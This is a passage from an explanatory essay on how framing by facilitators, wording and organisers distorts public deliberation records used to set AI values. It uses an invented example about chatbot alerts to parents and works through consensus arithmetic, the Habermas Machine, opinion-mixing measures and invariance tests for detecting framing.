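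| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI's researchers chose the prompts; models wrote the answers | A reasoning model or a researcher, then internal reviewers | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 successor | The same prompts, with six ready-made criteria for each; participants could add more | A language model, with human review | Not directly; 982 people ranked new answers |

In each exercise, the elicitor or a model it had instructed did most of the translating. The records still have value, because somebody has to turn "Never sexually harass" into a form that software can use, and participants may not know how. But this reliance on the elicitor's translation counts strongly against the first premise. No facilitator was involved when the wording changed in the last three exercises, and one of the two losses in the conversation about abortion came from instructions that a neutral facilitator would also have followed.

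Several proposals would give these jobs to other people. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public sets the objectives and experts write the rules meant to achieve them. This makes the translator's role explicit and suits subjects where experts know what works, such as mental health, though experts have their own views about what counts as working. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the selection step in Collective Constitutional AI offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating it as an election in which several principles win. A good voting rule would make the choice among principles fairer, but it would not affect which principles were on the ballot or their wording.

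*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with national models let citizens repeatedly revise the model's constitution. This could help with translation in particular, because participants in a second round could read "least scary" beside the story that the model refused to tell and say whether they had meant that.

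## Whether seeking consensus removes framing

A defender of neutral facilitation can still appeal to the third premise, that the need for consensus removes any framing that gets past the facilitator. One person's quirk shouldn't win everyone's agreement, and neither should a slant that somebody notices. For example, a parent who distrusts the police for private reasons can't put that distrust into a statement that seven other parents must accept. Heckmann's Socratic dialogues rely on the same safeguard.

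This works for slants that divide the participants. It works much less well for slants they share, and common framing reaches everyone.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose five parents decide separately whether to accept the statement "A chatbot should alert the family", and each accepts it with probability 0.6. The chance that all five accept is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. If the organisers' introduction is about child safety and raises every parent's probability to 0.8, the chance becomes 0.8⁵, or 0.328, about four times as high. If only one parent's probability rises to 0.8, perhaps because she has just watched a film about an overdose, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6⁴, or 0.104.

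| Case | One parent, asked alone, accepts | At least three of five accept | All five accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slant | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| One parent has a quirk | 80% (that parent) | 75% | 10% |
| The introduction slants all five | 80% | 94% | 33% |

Requiring unanimity weakens a slant that reaches only one parent. The film raises that parent's own chance of accepting by 20 percentage points, but it raises the chance that the group agrees by less than 3. Unanimity strengthens a slant that reaches every parent, because each becomes a third more likely to accept and these increases multiply. With eight parents, the introduction would make agreement about ten times as likely. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who notices the slant, but if nobody does, the slant has a larger effect.

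The effect is clearest when a group has to choose between statements. Suppose the facilitator offers the statement about alerts and an equally popular one about confidentiality, in random order, until the group accepts one. If the introduction favors neither, each wins half the time. If it increases support for only the statement about alerts, that statement wins 81% of the time when everyone has to agree, but 58% when a majority is enough. Requiring unanimity can therefore make a record more sensitive to shared framing than a simple vote.

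These figures assume that the parents decide independently, but in a discussion they influence each other. At the extreme, if four parents always follow the first speaker, the group accepts the statement 60% of the time without the slanted introduction and 80% of the time with it. The shared slant no longer compounds, but a private slant of the first speaker now has just as much effect, because unanimity no longer filters it out. Real groups fall somewhere between independence and this extreme. Discussion can also correct a slant if a parent points out that the introduction mentions only danger, but that is less likely when everyone has just read it.

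### Agreement without conviction

People may also accept a statement that they don't believe. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after they had heard several of his assistants give the same wrong answer. They gave that answer too about a third of the time, even though they could see the lines themselves. A parent who has never thought about chatbot alerts has even less basis for disagreeing when everyone else in the room agrees.

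Fatigue can have the same result, since everyone has to stay until the last parent stops objecting. So can deference, if the group includes a paediatrician and the others assume she must be right. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after a short conversation with an AI. The rating would be the same whether that person had reconsidered or had been tired, deferential or open to social influence.

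Vague wording is probably the easiest way to get everyone to agree. If each of the five parents has a 95% chance of accepting "Chatbots should treat young people with care", all five accept it 77% of the time, about ten times as often as the statement about alerts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that an AI mediator that aims for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. A developer who trains a model on the statement about care still has to decide what "care" means when a 15-year-old mentions drugs, so the parents' agreement leaves the contested question to the elicitor.

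An elicitor also can't detect framing from the level of agreement. In Google DeepMind's charity experiment, facilitators did not significantly change consensus, but one charity's share fell.

### Telling conformity from a change of mind

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating conformity from real revision by checking whether people stay in the same order, from least to most in favour, when a group's opinions change. Suppose four parents rate chatbot alerts from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion.

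| Parent | Before | After, if everyone moves halfway to the average | After, if they rethink individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Both outcomes contain the same four ratings, so the average and the spread can't distinguish them, but Kendall's tau can. It is the number of pairs of people who keep their order, minus the number who swap, divided by the total number of pairs. When everyone moves halfway to the average, all six pairs keep their order and tau is 1. When the parents rethink individually, three pairs keep their order and three swap, so tau is 0. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling opinion mixing. They regard it as a sign that people have engaged with the arguments, whereas a uniform drift towards the middle fits conformity.

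They applied the measure to two online deliberative polls run with Meta. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed safety in virtual worlds, and in 2023, 1,529 people from four countries discussed generative AI. Control groups answered the same two surveys without discussion or briefing. Opinions mixed more in the deliberating groups than in the control groups on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

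The difference was consistent but small. In the 2022 poll, the median tau was 0.248 with deliberation and 0.296 without it, so about 62% of pairs kept their order with deliberation and 65% without. The 2023 figures were about 66% and 69%. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened because people answered the same question twice. The control groups' opinions also moved closer together on nearly every question, so a narrower spread of opinion is not good evidence that a discussion produced agreement.

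An elicitor would also struggle to rule out conformity with this measure, because Goyal and colleagues calculated tau across all participants, who talked in separate rooms of about 5 to 12. If one room drifts towards a persuasive supporter and another towards a persuasive opponent, people from the two rooms will swap places in the overall order even though everyone has conformed. Facilitators who pull their groups in different directions would have the same effect. Framing shared by all the rooms could also change the order if it moves undecided people more than committed ones.

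To find out what changed people's opinions, the researchers studied a third event, in which 617 American students discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o rate 6,232 statements from the transcripts. When average support in a group's discussion was one point higher on a 0–2 scale, the group's opinion rose by about 1.6 points more on a 0–10 scale. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views, and it held even for people who had said nothing on the topic. New ideas made no detectable difference.

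Goyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people take up well-reasoned arguments. They may be right, but the event had no control group and they don't claim to show cause and effect. They also rated justification partly on whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story about an overdose would score well. An elicitor worried about framing has to ask which stories people heard, as well as whether those stories persuaded them.

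### Objections to consensus as a goal

Some political theorists object to consensus even when everyone sincerely accepts it. Chantal Mouffe argued in 1999 that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects who holds power at the time, so presenting it as the result of reason hides a political choice. Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation favours people who already know how to make calm, orderly arguments, and that groups listen more to high-status members. She preferred testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to look for common ground.

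Iris Marion Young warned that a search for the common good can press disadvantaged people to put their own experience aside. In 2001 she also objected that people may agree because they all reason from the same assumptions, and that a discussion within those assumptions gives them little reason to question them. This objection applies directly to framing. For example, the parents who read an introduction about child safety might argue for an hour about when a chatbot should send an alert, without anyone asking why a company's chatbot should be watching for confessions at all.

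Many deliberative democrats accept much of this but reply that a group can deliberate well without reaching agreement, because the record can include people's reasons and dissent. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes their alternative, meta-consensus, as a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations lead to different preferences. For example, two parents may want opposite rules for chatbots but agree that they differ because one gives more weight to safety and the other to trust.

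Researchers measure this with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate 20 to 40 considerations and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate, then take the gap between the two correlations. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap. If two parents' ratings and rankings both correlate at 0.1, the index is 1, even though they agree on very little. If their ratings correlate at 0.7 but their rankings at 0.2, the index is 0, because they share most of their considerations but draw different conclusions from them.

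Recording dissent would improve many records used in AI. A developer could learn that seven of eight parents wanted alerts when a life is at risk, and that the eighth objected because her brother stopped asking for help after his school reported him. A single agreed sentence would leave out her objection and the reason for it. But recording dissent does little about assumptions that nobody questions. The index has a similar limit, because the organisers still choose which considerations people rate, although according to Flechtner it has proved robust to conformity and to framing by experts in 19 real deliberations.

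### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

The best-known AI system for finding agreement is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. A group spends about 15 minutes on each question:

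1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. If one draft would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, that draft wins.
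5. The system repeats this to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those.
7. Participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The participants never talk to one another, so nobody has to contradict a colleague or hold out against a tired group. This removes some causes of insincere agreement. The participants' criticisms also had an effect, since they ranked revisions based on those criticisms above revisions by a system that had not received them.

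The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator, to compare the system with people. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The judges saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

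The machine's statements therefore do well on the endorsement test, but that is weak evidence that they are free of framing.

### Shifts in view and the minority's share

Participants also rated their own positions before and after the exercise. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the difference between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other. Agreement rose by about 8 percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise when 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

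So reading other people's opinions was not enough to bring groups together. The comparison doesn't show why the machine's statements brought them together, because only the participants who used the machine saw a text presented as their group's view. Such a text might help people understand one another, or people might use it to work out which view to conform to. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements people saw and how far they moved towards the majority, which is some evidence that people weren't moved simply by seeing the majority view repeated.

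The researchers also checked whether the statements neglected minorities. Software converted every opinion and statement into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The researchers used these positions to estimate how much weight each side had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

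The revised statements therefore gave the minority slightly more weight than its share of the group. But opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions where the group had disagreed at first, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The weights are also approximate, because a text's place on the line correlated only moderately with its writer's own rating (0.64). And a statement can lean towards the minority without including the minority's reasons.

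In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people representative of the British population discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine's statements had caused such shifts by leaning towards "agree", and found no significant link. They concluded that shared perspectives had emerged.

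That may be right, but all the groups also answered the same questions, so slanted wording could have moved them all the same way, as in the Finnish experiment. Balancing the submitted opinions, as the machine does, can't correct a slant that was already in them.

### Later criticism and follow-up

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the machine to produce convergence and then treated convergence as evidence of success. Flechtner objects more precisely that participants' rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or were given a framing they all find acceptable. Flechtner doesn't call the result wrong, but suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index to tell the two apart.

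Other critics doubt that agreement was the right goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions the nature of the agreement that such a machine generates. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe notes that Habermas himself did not want deliberation structured around reaching consensus. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that people who think an AI is neutral may examine its statements less critically. If so, appearing neutral would weaken the check that consensus is supposed to provide.

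The choice of questions drew criticism too. A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 that the researchers had written, and about 5,500 remained after vetting. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this lets the AI system define the political agenda, which the designers then filter. For the assembly, the researchers picked topics that earlier participants had rated as important, which partly answers the objection, but participants still had no say in the wording of the questions.

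*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the voting rule. The Schulze method lets even a slight majority override a minority, and the extra weight that Tessler and colleagues found for minorities holds only on average. The paper proposes a proportional veto, which would let a minority block a statement if all its members preferred a large enough share of the alternatives to it. The smaller the minority, the larger the share would have to be. In a group of five, two people could block a draft if both preferred more than 60% of the drafts to it, which means at least 10 out of 16.

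This would protect minorities in every discussion instead of on average. But Chooi and colleagues tested it only on ChatGPT-simulated preferences, and they acknowledge that the source of the alternatives has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. If all 16 drafts treat chatbot alerts as a question of child safety, a minority can veto the worst drafts but can't get one that treats them as a question of trust.

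People who use an AI mediator still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. Flechtner's evidence is a reason for caution. In 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies, the agents' opinions began only about a third as far apart as those of human participants. Agents that similar are likely to share slants, which unanimity does not filter out. Representatives that knew their users' opinions might do better, but when Flechtner gave agents profiles based on real participants, their opinions began further apart than people's do, and discussion still did not improve their score on the Deliberative Reason Index.

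### Exploring a disagreement instead

CONSIDER, a prototype that Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built at the University of Oxford, does not look for agreement at all. It is meant for disagreements such as those over abortion or war, where the researchers think there is often no principled middle ground. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that people understand their own beliefs better when they face serious opposition. A user goes through five stages, with different AI agents running on Meta's Llama 3:

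1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to confirm or amend.
3. Another agent writes a profile of somebody who holds an opposing view, including the values that person would not give up.
4. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or about values.
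5. Other models analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed and differed.

Writing the profile in advance keeps the opposing view stable. Otherwise the agent might adopt the user's wording and end up with only a weak reversal of the user's position. A stable opposing view has an advantage for an elicitor over a search for common ground, because the record could include a person's reply to a serious objection. Dana might say she wants alerts, hear the case for keeping a child's confidence, and add a condition that no one had asked her about.

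The tool can still introduce framing. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that users may adopt the system's vocabulary when it summarises their values, and that the opposing profiles may come from a narrow range of moral views. For example, a user who always faced a secular opponent on abortion would not learn how to answer a religious one. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped to identify such risks, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it helps people clarify their values.

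## How to measure framing and reduce it

An elicitor can measure how much of a record comes from framing with the invariance test, changing one part of the exercise at a time. The elicitor can't judge this from the facilitator's good conduct or the group's agreement. The test has several versions because framing can enter at several points.

### Which test detects which framing

| What the elicitor changes | What a difference reveals | What the test misses |
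|---|---|---|
| The facilitator, by random assignment | Facilitator-specific framing | Anything all the facilitators share |
| The wording, with one version for each random half | Common framing from the wording | Anything both wordings share |
| Whether a group has a facilitator at all | Influence that all the facilitators share | Framing in the question and materials |
| The form of record, such as a rule or a values card | Framing from the form | Framing earlier in the conversation |
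| The coders who turn transcripts into records | Framing in the translation | Framing earlier in the conversation |
| The elicitor, using two organisations with opposed views | The combined effect of their choices | Which choice mattered, and assumptions both organisations share |
| The date, by asking the same people again | Noise and short-lived influence | Framing that lasts |

The São Tomé forum used the first design, which is why it could show that leaders differed but not what they had in common.

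Values cards and rules are different forms of record, so comparing them requires a common measure. An elicitor could write 50 test conversations, such as one in which a 15-year-old mentions a friend's pills. Raters would decide what a chatbot should do in each conversation under each record, and the elicitor would count how often the answers differ.

The same measure works for independent coders. Arzberger and colleagues had two researchers sort the workshop material separately and then discuss their interpretations. They chose not to calculate a rate of agreement because they wanted to bring out different readings. That suits an exploratory study, but a developer who plans to train a model needs to know how often two other coders would have written a different principle.

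The broadest test is to use two elicitors with opposing interests. A child-safety charity and a digital privacy group could each write an introduction, choose facilitators and draft a record for a random half of the parents. If a chatbot behaved similarly under both records, that would be strong evidence against framing by either organisation, since they have reason to favour different answers. But this would cost about twice as much as using one elicitor.

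Asking people to rate the same thing again later shows how much their answers vary when nothing else has changed. In one set of training data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave exactly the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They judged that 57% of these cases involved content that gave no basis for a preference, such as a greeting, and that in 32% people had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind.

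Asking "Do you still agree?" is a weak version of this test, because people in Wu's experiment readily defended responses they had rejected. Showing participants their own record beside the one the other wording produced is better. Even a steady answer can mislead, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both pass a retest while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they understand such terms.

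### A worked measurement

Suppose the organisers of the parents' meetings recruit 24 facilitators and randomly assign ten groups to each. Every facilitator introduces five groups with the text about child safety and five with the text about private conversations. At the end, the organisers record what percentage of each group supports alerts. Among groups with the same facilitator and introduction, this percentage has a standard deviation of 20 points.

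They first estimate how much the facilitators differ:

1. They average each facilitator's ten groups. Everyone used both introductions equally often, so the wording affects all 24 averages alike.
2. They measure the spread of the averages, which have a standard deviation of 8.7 points.
3. They work out the spread that chance would produce if all the facilitators were the same. For averages of ten groups it is 20/√10, or 6.3 points.
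4. They remove the part due to chance. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the rest is √(8.7² − 6.3²), or about 6 points.

Chance alone would produce a spread of 8.7 points or more in only about one in a hundred such studies, so the facilitators probably differ.

The organisers then compare the two introductions. Support averages 62% after the safety introduction and 51% after the one about private conversations, a gap of 11 points. Each average comes from 120 groups, so the standard error of the gap is 20 × √(1/120 + 1/120), or about 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16 points. Differences between facilitators don't add to this error, because each facilitator ran five groups with each introduction. If 12 facilitators had used only one introduction and the other 12 only the second, the standard error would have been about 3.6 points.

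As with Tom and Ruth, averaging over facilitators removes most of the first effect. With 24 of them, the average is typically off by only 6/√24, or 1.2 points. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the wording, because the wording pushes all the groups that hear it in the same direction on average. If the organisers had used the safety introduction in all 240 groups, they would have reported 62% support with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The other introduction produces 51%, which is well outside that margin.

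In the four-part model of a record, the gap is the difference between two amounts of common framing. It doesn't show where the parents' own view lies. The introduction about private conversations might be fair and the other one slanted by 11 points, or they might be slanted by 5.5 points each, in opposite directions.

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what can be inferred from such data. They assume that people who would give the same answer under both framings really hold that view. If the safety introduction also never makes anyone less favourable to alerts, then the 51% who support alerts even after hearing about private conversations would support them under either framing, and the 38% who oppose them even after hearing about safety would oppose them under either. True support then lies between 51% and 62%. Among the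 89% with a consistent view, 57% are in favour. The data don't show what the other 11% want, and if they took their answer from the introduction, they may have had no view of their own.

Some parents might instead turn against alerts because the safety introduction strikes them as manipulative. If any number of parents could do this, true support could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. At the lower extreme, 13% support alerts whichever introduction they hear, 49% only after the one about safety and 38% only after the other, and everybody who switches is really opposed. This is far-fetched, but it shows how much the narrow range depends on assuming that people move in only one direction. The organisers could check this assumption by inviting some parents back to hear the other introduction and counting how many switch the unexpected way, although the first introduction might still influence them.

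### Materials that opponents have approved

Deliberative polls have well-developed safeguards against slanted materials. According to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers publish the briefing materials, and participants develop their own questions for competing experts and political leaders. For America in One Room, a national event in the United States, policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted the briefing booklet, according to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases. This lets opponents object to slanted wording before participants read it.

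When asked how participants come to accept the experts as neutral, Stanford's organisers replied that the experts and advisory groups are balanced and that participants rate them and the materials very highly. These ratings are a kind of endorsement test, but participants who have seen only one booklet can't easily tell what it left out.

A booklet can also be balanced between supporters and opponents of a proposal while framing the issue in only one way. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, gives the example of a 2007 deliberative poll in Brussels, where opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% to 42% among 367 people from 27 European countries. The booklet set out four approaches to pensions, with arguments for and against in separate columns, and the organisers had consulted members of four of the European Parliament's eight party groups. But it opened by warning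 that ageing would seriously affect the economy, and the only facts it listed were about the changing age of the population. Most of the arguments on both sides were about economic consequences, and only the last four of the 18 concerned matters such as fairness, hard physical work or the risk of poverty.

Barisione recommends counterframes, which are different accounts of what an issue is about, as well as counterarguments within a single account. He did not measure whether the economic framing caused the shift, and says it would take an experiment to separate the effect of the framing from that of good arguments. Many participants may simply have learned something, since pensions do have to be paid for. Organisers could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a booklet that opens with how much a 64-year-old builder can still be expected to lift.

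Barisione suggests that organisers find counterframes by asking parties, trade unions, academics and other groups how each would describe the issue. The organisers would then identify the basic framings, perhaps only two or three, and invite people who represent each one to speak and to help write the materials. He cites experiments on political tolerance in which a free-speech framing and a public-order framing seemed to cancel each other out when people encountered both. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, found that conversations between citizens can remove the influence of framing under certain conditions. Barisione's remedy takes time and requires an elicitor willing to let others challenge its account of the topic.

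Other evidence from deliberative polls is reassuring about group dynamics but less informative about framing that all groups share. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined 2,601 pairs of groups and issues from 21 polls and found no routine or strong tendency for members to converge, for groups to become more extreme, or for opinion to move towards the views of men, the better educated or the better off. But suppose a slanted booklet raises support by 10 points in every group. A group that rises from 60 to 70 moves towards its nearer extreme, while one that rises from 40 to 50 moves away from its nearer extreme. The average of the two shows no polarisation, although the booklet has shifted both.

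Vetting the booklet may also miss the part of the event that matters most, the discussions. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a poll around New Haven, Connecticut, in which half the participants discussed revenue sharing between towns first and an airport expansion second, and the other half discussed them in the reverse order. This helped separate the effect of discussing a topic from the effects of the rest of the event. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the discussions caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, while the invitation, briefing materials and casual conversation mattered less. The discussions had a smaller effect on views of the airport, a familiar local issue.

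The questionnaire needs the same scrutiny as the booklet. A 2007 poll in Sofia included the statement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone". Agreement rose from 60% to 69%, even as support for keeping Roma in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. The statement combines a claim about living conditions with a hint about who is to blame, so it is hard to tell which part people agreed with.

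### Letting participants set the terms

An elicitor can also leave more of the choices to participants. In Arzberger and colleagues' workshops, the participants were researchers who worked from incidents they had noted down themselves. To avoid priming them, the organisers gave them no list of values. They named some values that a standard list might well omit, such as intellectual humility and the uniqueness of a research contribution.

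The organisers still defined values as principles, commitments and qualities that matter in one's work, provided a set of labelled images to choose from, and asked each group to complete a sentence beginning "We want an LLM that lets us". This opening implies that the group wants a language model. Several groups nevertheless treated not using the model as a legitimate response, so the sentence did not suppress that view.

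No group in the study received a list of values, so the study can't show how much priming the open format avoided. The format was also demanding, and participants often struggled to get from an incident to a value and then to a design. Arzberger and colleagues warn that such methods can shift work onto users who have neither the time nor the wish to do it.

Participants' own cases are also biased, because people can report only the problems they noticed. Few parents would bring a case about drugs, for example, since most would never learn what their child had told a chatbot. An elicitor could reasonably take some cases from participants and add others they are unlikely to have encountered.

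### Disclosure and published transcripts

Arzberger and colleagues disclose that most of their team identify as White Europeans and that academic work has shaped their understanding of values, which they write may make them less sensitive to how people outside universities express theirs. Such a disclosure takes little effort and helps readers know what to look for, but it doesn't change what the participants said.

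Telling participants about the elicitor's commitments beforehand could affect their answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw a description of an AI's values before writing with its help, and one group saw these values compared with their own. As the title indicates, people relied on the AI less. Lower reliance does not establish that their texts came closer to their own views. Like a warning about moderators, disclosure might push answers away from what the organisers favour. An elicitor can check for this by disclosing its commitments to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' answers.

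Published transcripts let outsiders find changes that the elicitor missed or did not mention, such as the restriction to Christians that was left out of one woman's values card. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since parents may not talk about their children's drug use if strangers will read it, even with names removed. A transcript also shows only the conversation that took place, so publishing the facilitator's instructions and the rejected drafts of the record would give critics a better idea of what else could have happened.

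### Reporting sensitivity beside each value

Once an elicitor has measured framing, it can include the result in the record. In the invented example, the entry might read:

- **Statement:** A chatbot should alert the family when a 15-year-old says they have taken drugs.
- **Support:** 62% after an introduction about safety and 51% after one about private conversations.
- **Differences between facilitators:** a standard deviation of about 6 points.
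- **Main objection:** Young people will stop asking for help if they expect to be reported.

A single figure of 56% or 57% would leave out all of this, and such details can matter. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. They also found that traits such as age or ideology explained little or none of the inconsistency, so an elicitor can't use them to screen out unreliable people in advance. It is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers produces a better model.

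Adding a few lines to a record takes little effort, but the tests needed to fill them in require many groups. With 40 groups instead of 240, the standard error of the gap between introductions would be 6.3 points, and the organisers could easily miss an effect of 11 points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated or reworded items can be informative, so an elicitor could save the larger tests for the values most in dispute.

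### Too many framings to test

Nobody can test every framing. Ten features with two versions each already give 1,024 ways of running the same exercise, and any exercise has far more than ten features.

An elicitor can reduce part of this difficulty by varying several features at once. The 240 groups could also be randomly assigned one of two question orders and one of two opening exercises. Each analysis would still compare 120 groups with 120, with about the same standard error, although the organisers would learn little about particular combinations of features.

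Testing a few opposed framings can also put rough limits on the effect, so the elicitor doesn't need to know about every framing. A developer mainly needs to know whether framing could change what the model does in a serious dispute, and the people in the dispute usually know which descriptions favour each side. If support for alerts stays high whether privacy campaigners or bereaved parents write the introduction, milder introductions will probably give results in between.

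This reply has two weak points. Goldin and Reck's wider range shows that the limits can fail if some people react against a framing. Opposed sides may also share an assumption, and then neither will propose the framing that challenges it. Inviting people who aren't usually part of the dispute, such as the 15-year-olds themselves, would help with the second problem, but an elicitor can't prove that it has found every such assumption and can only report which framings it tried.

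### What to do with a value that changes

A developer should deal with unstable values before training, because later checks may not reveal the problem. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing the labels of close comparisons did more damage. With 30% reversed, one model changed its preference in 40% of cases when the reversals were among the closest pairs, and in 23% when they were among the clearest. Answers that depend on framing are probably often close calls too.

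The developer's response should depend on why the value changed. If participants had no view, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding their answers or giving them less weight. If participants misunderstood the question, the elicitor should rewrite it and ask again. If support varies but clearly stays on the same side, as it would at 85% and 74%, the developer can use the value and report the range.

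The parents' answers are harder to use because 51% is too close to an even split to count as majority support. The elicitor should show the parents both introductions and both results and ask them to settle the conflict, as a facilitator could with Dana. Any condition they add creates a new statement, which needs its own test with opposed wordings.

If the answer still changes with the framing, the developer shouldn't treat either version as the public's value when training a model. It could let families choose a setting, although that gives the decision to parents rather than to the 15-year-old. Otherwise it has to pick a default, since a chatbot told about the drugs will either send an alert or not. It should then publish its reasons and present the default as its own decision.
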